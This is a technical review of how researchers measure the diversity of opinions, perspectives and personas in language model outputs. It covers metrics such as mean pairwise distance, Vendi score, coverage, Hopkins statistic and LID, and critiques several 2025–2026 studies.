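1. A language model lists the individual opinions in the response. These are judgements, recommendations and claims about causes that someone could agree or disagree with. It leaves out plain facts, practical instructions, self-descriptions and empty hedges such as "It's complex".
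2. An embedding model turns each opinion into a vector.
3. Mean pairwise distance measures how widely the opinions spread within one experimental condition. The number of opinion clusters and the Vendi score serve as secondary measures, computed on equal numbers of opinions.
4. Two further scores measure how far the opinions from two conditions overlap.

The first step matters because the study compares single answers with group discussions. About 40% of the discussion responses contained phrases acknowledging another speaker, compared with 1.5% of the single answers. Embedding whole responses would count that difference in format as a difference in content.

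The simpler overlap score is the unique cluster ratio, the share of one condition's opinion clusters that have no close match in the other condition. The second score uses the Vendi score (VS):

$$\beta = \text{VS}(A \cup B) - w_A\,\text{VS}(A) - w_B\,\text{VS}(B),$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two conditions' shares of the opinions. If each condition has the same four equally common, wholly different opinions, β is 4 − 4 = 0. If they share none, it is 8 − 4 = 4. But two conditions with 40 opinions each and none in common would score 40, so β also rises with the diversity inside each condition. Dividing the pooled diversity by the average, as van Dam does for forest plots, gives 2 in both cases without overlap.

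Yao checked 398 opinions extracted from 30 responses and accepted 98.2% of them. A Claude model accepted 98.4% of a larger sample. Nearly everything on the lists is therefore an opinion from the response, but these checks don't measure how many opinions the extraction missed.

A second extraction model produced almost the same ranking of 20 conditions, with a correlation of 0.986. But for individual responses, the two models' lists had an average overlap of 0.57, where 1 means identical lists. The method is therefore better for comparing averages over many questions than for describing a single response.

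### Personas, temperature and discussion

The experiment put 100 questions from WildChat, on subjects such as capitalism, gender and religion, to seven chat models. Each model answered as an ordinary assistant or as 20 personas described at four levels of detail. The shortest description gave only an occupation, such as elementary school teacher. The next added a name, age, race, gender and location. The third added details such as income, religion and politics, and the fullest gave a life story of about 150 words.

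The table gives the mean pairwise distance for single answers at four of the five settings.

| Model | No persona | Occupation | With demographics | With life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.722 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.705 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.616 |
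| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.695 |

Naming an occupation increased the distance for every model. Adding demographics then lowered it for five of the seven, though only slightly for Grok and Qwen. Yao suggests that extra attributes may push a model towards stereotypes.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most 0.004, and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives added at most 0.015. The small effect of temperature fits Tevet and Berant's finding that temperature mostly changes the form of a text.

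Part of the gain from occupations may come simply from using 20 different prompts instead of repeating one. A control condition that replaced the occupations with five short personality descriptions gives some idea of how much, since it achieved about 37% of the occupations' gain on average.

Yao also compared two longer formats, in which personas with life stories either answered two follow-up questions or discussed the topic in a group of five. On average, 79% of the opinion clusters in one format had no close match in the other. The figure was 29% between random halves of the answers generated without personas, so Yao concludes that roughly half of each format's clusters are truly absent from the other.

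That baseline is probably too low, because opinions from detailed personas are more spread out and so match less often. When Yao split the 20 personas into groups of five, all giving single answers, 59% to 82% of one group's clusters were missing from another. These groups contained different personas, so they aren't an exact baseline either. Running the same five personas twice in the same format would provide an exact baseline.

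### Disagreement or a wider range of subjects

The mean pairwise distance between opinions can be higher because they disagree more or because they cover more subjects. Suppose an embedding places opposite claims about the same subject 0.2 apart and claims about different subjects 0.7 apart. If two identical opinions say that closing a street helps shops and two other identical opinions say that it hurts them, the mean distance is 0.13. Four opinions that all support the closure, each for a reason on a different subject, have a mean distance of 0.70, about five times as high.

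The published examples show this kind of widening. One question is why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Without personas, DeepSeek's opinions concern socialisation, insecurity and status. With personas, they also mention fathers as heads of the household, school principals and girls whose classmates call them bossy. None of the eight published opinions contradicts another, but the question leaves little room for opposing views because it presupposes that the discomfort exists.

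Yao also gave discussion groups different instructions after a shared first round. The table covers the later rounds, and its cluster counts are based on equal numbers of opinions.

| Instruction | Opinions per question | Mean pairwise distance | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the discussion | 71.7 | 0.723 | 57.3 |
| Seek agreement | 94.6 | 0.690 | 45.9 |
| Bring out disagreement | 120.4 | 0.716 | 56.9 |
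| Add new viewpoints | 79.6 | 0.680 | 57.1 |

Asking for disagreement produced many more opinions but no more dispersion than the neutral instruction. Yao suggests that rebuttals stay on the subject of the points they answer. If so, the agents may have disagreed more without raising the score. Or they may have ignored the instruction, and there is no way to tell without stance labels. The score fell when agents sought agreement, but restating a shared position also narrows the range of subjects.

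Crowdworkers read pairs of responses and chose the one with the broader range of viewpoints. They chose the occupation-only response in 44% of judgements and the one with a life story in 27%, whereas mean pairwise distance was slightly higher with life stories for most models. The raters were told to ignore biographical detail that made no new point, so the embedding distances may reflect such detail. However, the human judgements are inconclusive, because the difference between the two percentages could be due to chance and the raters compared single responses instead of whole sets.

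A clearer test would sort the extracted opinions by subject and then label each one's stance. The number of subjects would show how broad the discussion is, and the split of stances within each subject would show how much the opinions disagree.

### Perspectives in book reviews

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compare models with people by looking at the mix of subjects in each text. They used 100 books from the review site Goodreads, with 1,500 human reviews of each:

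1. Split the reviews into sentences and turn each sentence into an embedding.
2. Cluster the sentences from 1,000 of the human reviews of a book. Each cluster is an "aspect", and sentences that fit no cluster drop out.
3. Represent each review by how its sentences are divided among the aspects.
4. Cluster these representations into five groups, called perspectives.
5. Assign the held-out human reviews and the models' reviews to the same aspects and perspectives.

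A review with three sentences about the plot and one about the writing has a mix of 0.75 plot and 0.25 writing. Coverage is the percentage of human aspects or perspectives that appear at least once in a set of reviews. The held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives on average.

| Model | Aspects, baseline | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, baseline | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
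| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% | 39.5% |

When given personas, Gemini mentioned nearly every aspect but covered only a third of the perspectives. Majer and colleagues conclude that the variety of aspects is "merely performative", because the reviews combine those aspects in similar ways.

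Review length may explain part of this result. The definition uses the share of sentences on each aspect, but the implementation uses the number of sentences. For example, if one review has one sentence on the plot and one on the writing, and a longer review has five on each, their shares are identical, but the Euclidean distance between their counts is 5.7. A review with two sentences on the plot and none on the writing is only 1.4 from the first. Clustering on counts can therefore separate reviews by length. Human reviews on Goodreads range from a few words to long essays, while the reviews a model writes from one prompt probably vary less in length.

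These perspectives also don't record whether the reviewer liked the book. Two reviewers who discuss the plot and the writing equally get the same mix even if one praises both and the other condemns both. Majer and colleagues show a cluster about must-read lists that contains both a recommendation and a complaint that the book didn't deserve its place. They treat this as a clustering error, but it is expected from embeddings that group sentences by subject.

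Star ratings measure stance more directly. On ten of the books, human ratings averaged 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.30, while GPT-4.1 mini's averaged 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.57. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini's average fell to 3.48, close to the human average, but its standard deviation rose only to 0.70. Gemini's ratings with personas varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.98, even though Gemini covered fewer perspectives.

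### Covering every view and matching its frequency

A set of answers can include every view and still misrepresent how common each one is. Suppose 70% of residents want to close a street, 20% oppose it and 10% want to close it only at weekends. If a model gives these answers 98, 1 and 1 times out of 100, it covers all three views, but a pollster relying on it would conclude that almost nobody opposes the closure.

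Majer and colleagues distinguish Overton pluralism, which means covering the full range of views, from distributional pluralism, which means matching how often people hold each view. Overton pluralism suits a reader who wants an overview of a debate, while distributional pluralism suits a simulated survey. A model that matches human frequencies will often leave rare views out of a small sample. If 2% of people hold a view, it has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent answers but only a 28% chance in 16.

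The study compares frequencies using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they differ. With personas, Gemini's divergence from the human distribution of aspects fell from 0.22 to 0.12, the lowest of the five models. The paper doesn't report the divergence between two sets of human reviews, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.12 is sampling noise.

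A model can also cover few perspectives and still match most people fairly well. The normalised entropy of the human perspectives averaged 0.50, on a scale where five equally common groups would score 1. A split of 79%, 8%, 5%, 4% and 4% would score about 0.50. A model that placed every review in the largest group would then cover only 20% of the perspectives, but 79% of reviewers would share the one it covered. Its divergence from the human distribution would be about 0.08 using natural logarithms, which is within the models' baseline range of 0.07 to 0.09. The models may therefore be missing mainly small groups. That is still a serious failure if the purpose is to represent minority views, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 mini's reviews ignore what most readers discuss.

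### Diversity of factual claims

Answers can also differ in the facts they present. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measures epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a model's output. Its method splits responses into individual claims and groups those with the same meaning, so rewording a claim doesn't raise the score.

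"Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models" tested 27 models on 155 topics, using 200 prompt variations drawn from real chats. Nearly all the models produced a less diverse set of claims than a basic web search. Newer models tended to produce more diverse claims than older ones, but diversity was lower in larger models. Giving models retrieved documents increased the diversity of their claims, though the benefit varied by country.

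A web search is a demanding comparison because its results come from many authors, while each set of responses comes from one model. A wider range of claims is not always better, since false claims also increase diversity. Epistemic diversity also doesn't measure stance, because two answers can cite the same facts about traffic and trade and reach opposite conclusions about the street.

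## Measuring diversity of personas

Researchers and developers prompt language models to play many people, for example to answer a survey or test a product. These personas can vary in three separate ways: in their descriptions, in the texts the model writes under them, and in how they answer or act. Suppose a model plays three residents who each comment on a plan to close a street to cars, then rate it from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

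| Description | Comment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Florist in Lyon who keeps bees | "My customers walk, but my flowers come by van." | 3 |
| Retired bus driver in Lagos | "After thirty years at the wheel, I could go either way." | 3 |
| Law student in Chicago who cycles | "I'd love the space, though my aunt needs her car." | 3 |

The descriptions and comments all differ, but all three ratings are the same, so the ratings have an effective number of 1. Someone who measured only the descriptions would wrongly expect the ratings to vary.

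*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that personas made the wording of creative writing more varied, but only with larger models. Adding fine detail to the personas made no noticeable difference. The paper leaves variety of content to future work.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that persona embeddings moved closer together as the descriptions gained attributes. A more similar format among longer descriptions may partly explain this. In a more direct comparison with people, the differences between a model's personas on political opinions, moral judgements and website ratings had a weak or negative correlation with the differences between the matching human groups.

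### The shape of a simulated population

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use the term persona collapse for a population of personas that behave too much alike despite their different descriptions. They tested for it as follows:

1. They drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation and hobbies. Five of the attributes set a low, neutral or high level for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness.
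2. They removed incomplete or contradictory profiles, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144.
3. Eight models played every persona and rated 44 statements from a standard personality questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. They treated each persona's 44 ratings as a point in a 44-dimensional space and compared the points with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

Three measures describe the resulting cloud of points. For coverage, Xiao and colleagues draw a sphere around each person's point that just reaches their $k$-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one persona. A low value means the personas leave parts of the human range empty. But coverage ignores personas that lie outside every sphere, and it can be high even when the personas vary along few dimensions. In one of Xiao and colleagues' illustrations, points along a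 single line reach a coverage of 0.89.

The Hopkins statistic detects clustering. It compares the distance from random locations to the nearest persona with the distance from a persona to its nearest neighbour:

$$H = \frac{\text{sum of distances from random locations}}{\text{sum from random locations} + \text{sum from personas}}.$$

Randomly scattered personas give about 0.5, tight clusters give values near 1, and a regular grid gives values near 0. The statistic does not show whether the personas are close to real people. It also can't distinguish clusters from a thin line, because most random locations are far from the personas in both cases.

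Local intrinsic dimension (LID) estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. On a line, doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a plane it takes in four times as many, and in more dimensions the number grows faster still. If $r_\ell$ is the distance from a point to its $\ell$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

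A low LID indicates a population that varies in only a few ways, even if its coverage is high. But random answers also vary in many ways, so a high LID can be a sign of noise.

The table also includes fidelity and the high–low gap, which measure how the personas express their assigned traits and are explained later in this section.

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins | LID | Fidelity | High–low gap |
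|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
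| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-4B has the best coverage, but its answers vary in only half as many dimensions as people's. MiniMax-M2-Her has the highest LID and no sign of clustering, but its personas cover only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. It would look like the most diverse model if coverage were not measured. CoSER-Llama-8B does poorly on all three measures. Its Hopkins statistic of 0.91 means that random locations are about ten times as far from the nearest persona as personas are from their nearest neighbours.

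The human coverage of 1.00 comes from comparing the 2,058 people with themselves, so it is not a realistic target. With $k = 5$, for example, a new sample of 1,144 people from the same population would score about 0.89, since some spheres would be empty by chance. Qwen3-4B's 0.80 is fairly close to that score.

Some of the clustering may come from the descriptions. Each of the five traits has only three levels, giving 243 possible combinations and about five personas per combination. A model that followed the levels closely would produce separate clusters, while people's traits vary gradually. Seven of the eight models have an LID between 4.6 and 7.3, which is consistent with answering mainly from the five trait labels and ignoring the other 21 attributes. Assigning the traits on a continuous scale would show how much of the clustering remains.

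Another limitation is that the human sample covers only the United States, while the personas come from several countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative because a worldwide sample would be harder to cover. But an accurate simulation of people in other countries might fall outside the American range, which would lower coverage without any collapse. In a fairer comparison, they gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 people in the human sample. A two-dimensional plot shows the model's answers in separate clusters and the human answers spread evenly, but such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

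### Response range on single questions

Coverage, the Hopkins statistic and LID describe the whole population, so Xiao and colleagues also looked at each question separately. If $p_c$ is the share of personas that choose option $c$, the response range is

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}.$$

The effective number of answer options in use ranges from 1 to 5. People averaged 3.69 on the personality questions. CoSER-Llama-8B averaged 1.36 because it answered only 1, 3 or 5, and chose 3 in 83.7% of cases.

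The response range doesn't measure whether answers to different questions vary independently. If half the personas answered 1 to every question and the other half answered 5, each question would have a range of 2, even though the population would contain only two patterns of answers. LID is meant to detect that kind of uniformity.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 131 moral dilemmas, also rated from 1 to 5, and with written self-introductions. The LID figures are comparable only within a column, because the three tasks use different spaces.

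| Model | Range, personality | Range, moral | LID, personality | LID, moral | LID, introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 2.99 | 5.3 | 41.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 1.20 | 7.3 | 15.1 | 17.5 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 4.27 | 4.6 | 45.3 | 21.4 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 2.86 | 22.3 | 42.6 | 26.5 |

The models rank very differently on different tasks. CoSER-Llama-8B has the narrowest range of the eight models on personality and the widest on moral questions. Qwen3-4B has the best coverage on personality, but on 17 of the moral dilemmas all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer. Testing a model on one task is therefore a poor way to predict how varied its personas will be on another.

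The study has no human answers to its moral dilemmas, so it is unclear which model's variation is realistic. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral ratings. With four political groups and 1,144 personas, chance alone would give about 0.3%, so the assigned politics had almost no detectable effect. One reason may be the prompt, which gives the model a persona and then tells it to judge as an impartial observer. A model that followed the second instruction would suppress the differences the test is meant to measure.

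### Fidelity and exaggeration

Most tests of personas check whether each one stays in character. Xiao and colleagues measure this fidelity as the rank correlation between a persona's assigned trait level and its score on the questionnaire. They also calculate Cohen's $d$ (the "high–low gap" in the results table), which is the difference between the average scores of the high and low groups divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

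All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 have a gap of more than 7. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with differences between groups of people, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5, and conclude that models achieve fidelity by exaggerating the traits.

That comparison is too harsh, because those human groups differ in something other than the trait itself. If people's scores on a trait follow a bell curve, the gap between the top third and the bottom third is about 4.1. Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are close to this value, but the other five general and role-play models that follow their personas well far exceed it. The exaggeration is therefore real but smaller than the original comparison suggests.

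The same example shows that high fidelity doesn't require exaggeration. Sorting people into thirds by their own scores would give a fidelity of about 0.94, the same as Qwen3-32B's, but with a gap less than a third as large as the model's. Once a model has separated the three levels completely, fidelity can hardly rise further, but the gap can keep growing.

A large gap can also come from low variation within each group rather than from extreme answers. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the high and low averages can differ by at most 4 points. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 standard deviations therefore implies a typical standard deviation of less than 0.3 points within each group. Its personas with the same trait level get almost the same score, whatever their age, job or country.

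### Adding personas or training on characters

Sampling more personas did little to fill the gaps. Xiao and colleagues drew between 50 and 1,100 personas from each population. As the number grew, the models gained little coverage or LID, and their Hopkins statistics moved further from 0.5. The new descriptions mostly produced answers that fell into the existing clusters. Xiao and colleagues added personas played by one model at a time, so they did not test whether combining several models would help.

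Training models to play characters didn't help either. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on literary characters, has a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B in a similar way, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, a version of the same model trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, reached only 0.38.

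The study doesn't show whether ordinary post-training causes the collapse, because all the starting models had already been through it. It also includes no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Optimising a population for spread

A different approach is to design the descriptions so that the answers spread out. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, did this with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Here the program writes 25 personas for a given setting, such as workers' reactions to automation. The personas answer a questionnaire about two or three attitudes, and the average answer on each attitude gives the persona's position. Six measures then score the population:

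| Measure | What it computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of random positions that have a persona nearby | Crowding in the covered areas |
| Convex hull volume | Volume of the smallest convex shape around all personas | An empty interior |
| Mean pairwise distance | Average distance between personas | Large gaps between clusters |
| Minimum pairwise distance | Distance between the two closest personas | All the other personas |
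| Dispersion (lower is better) | Radius of the largest empty region | All the smaller gaps |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | Difference from an evenly scattered population | Whether real people are evenly scattered |

Paglieri and colleagues use all six metrics because each is easy to exploit by itself. For example, a few extreme personas can produce a large convex hull even if the middle is empty.

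In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao and colleagues measure how much of the human range a population covers, while Paglieri and colleagues measure coverage of the whole space of possible answers. A population full of combinations of answers that almost no real person would give could therefore do well on all six of their measures. This suits their purpose of testing products against rare users, but it wouldn't suit an opinion poll.

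They therefore made a separate comparison with 1,000 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The table shows the results for the best program and three alternatives. The first is a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to produce diverse personas. The second is Nemotron Personas, a dataset based on US demographic statistics. The third gives the model only a name.

| Method | Coverage, new questionnaires | Hull volume | Mean distance | Coverage of human answers |
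|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.82 | 0.36 | 2.72 | 62.9% |
| Claude's program | 0.65 | 0.18 | 2.41 | 54.1% |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.56 | 51.5% |
| Name only | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 28.1% |

The last column is the strongest evidence, because the search didn't optimise for it. About 98% of the evolved personas fell within the human range, so the extra spread didn't come from bizarre answers.

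The comparison with Nemotron is less informative. The evolved program is given the attitudes that the questionnaire will measure, and some of its descriptions state the persona's position as a number. One unemployed electrician describes his sense of threat from AI as "sky-high at 0.91". The questionnaire then partly tests whether the model can act on a number in its prompt. Nemotron's descriptions contain no such information. Claude's program is the fairer comparison because it is also given the attitudes.

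The Nemotron figures are also inconsistent. When Paglieri and colleagues increased the population from 25 to 100, Nemotron's mean pairwise distance fell from 2.56 to 0.90. The average distance in a random sample shouldn't depend on the sample's size, so something else must have changed between the two tests. Nemotron also dropped from second to fourth of the five methods, although they reported that the order stayed the same.

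These results are consistent with the finding that extra personas don't help. Xiao and colleagues combined attributes at random, while the evolved program sets each persona's position. The scoring is also less demanding, because it averages the answers on each attitude. Two personas with the same averages count as identical even if they disagree on every question, and a population can fill a space of two or three attitudes without the detailed variation that LID measures in 44 separate answers.

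### Several replies in one conversation

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that base models make better simulated users than assistants do. A base model has learned from text by many different authors, so they describe it as a persona mixture model:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\,p(z \mid c)\,dz.$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is the next message, and $z$ is the speaker's identity and state of mind. The conversation makes some speakers more likely than others, and the model writes as if it had picked one of them. On this view, post-training replaces this mixture of speakers with a single assistant's voice.

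To test this, they had models write the user's next message eight times for each of about 1,000 WildChat conversations. They averaged the Vendi scores of the sets of eight messages. They also used MAUVE, which compares the embeddings of all the model's messages with those of real users' messages and gives 1 if the two collections are indistinguishable. In a "tandem" model, an assistant chooses among messages that a base model wrote.

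| Model | Distinct-2 | Vendi score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 0.89 | 5.98 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 24B, post-trained | 0.93 | 5.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.88 | 6.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.71 | 3.27 | 0.87 |
| Tandem: Qwen3-14B chooses from Mistral base | 0.85 | 5.06 | 0.97 |

The base models do best on the Vendi score and on MAUVE, which supports Kang and colleagues' argument. But the three measures rank the post-trained models differently. Mistral has the most varied wording in the table but resembles real users the least. Post-trained Qwen repeats itself much more within a conversation, yet its messages as a whole are closer to those of real users.

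The Vendi score here measures variation within one conversation, not across personas. It can't show whether eight different messages come from eight imagined speakers or from one speaker who keeps changing their mind. The data contain only one real message for each point in a conversation, so there is no human score to compare with, and a score of 6 could be too high. The calculation also removes exact duplicates, which makes repetitive models look more varied. Seven copies of one message and one unrelated message would score 2 instead of 1.46.

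### Differences between personas and instability within one

Suppose two populations each have three personas, and every persona rates the street plan three times. In the first population, one persona always answers 2, another always 3 and the third always 4. In the second, every persona gives all three answers in a random order. A single round of questions could produce a 2, a 3 and a 4 in either population, but only the first contains three different opinions.

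Repeating the task separates differences between personas from random variation between attempts. Xiao and colleagues collected three self-introductions from every persona and measured seven features, including vocabulary, length and emotional words. For each feature, they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from differences between personas. The average was 0.51 for Qwen3-4B and only 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her, so most of MiniMax's variety in these features is random. However, 13.6% of Qwen3-4B's introductions open with the same sentence pattern.

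These are mostly features of style, and a real person might also use different words each time while keeping the same opinions. The personality analysis uses only one set of answers per persona, so it can't separate stable differences from noise. MiniMax's high LID, wide response range and low fidelity on that questionnaire are all to be expected if many of its answers were random. Asking each persona the same questions several times would test this.

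Even stable answers to a questionnaire may not predict how a persona behaves in use. Paglieri and colleagues had their personas argue after a car crash. Personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while some of the evolved ones lost their temper. This suggests that the variety carries over to behaviour, but the evidence is mostly selected examples. The evolved personas' texts also scored higher on embedding measures, which Paglieri and colleagues warn are noisy for open-ended text.

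Kang and colleagues directly measured how many wishes simulated users reveal per message in a travel-planning task. Each simulated user had a private list of wishes, and a language model marked when the user revealed them. Real users mentioned 0.9 wishes per message on average and base models 0.9 to 1.2, while post-trained models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6. One post-trained model, asked only how it was doing, replied that it wanted outdoor seating. The gap is partly an artefact, because post-trained models copy the wording of the list, which makes their wishes easier to detect.

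A persona's statements about its own behaviour are weaker evidence than the behaviour itself. Kang and colleagues point out that people often don't do what they say they will, so asking a simulated person about future actions reveals intentions at best. They suggest asking what the person has just done instead, but the answer is still only a statement. A direct test would give every persona the same task and compare their choices.
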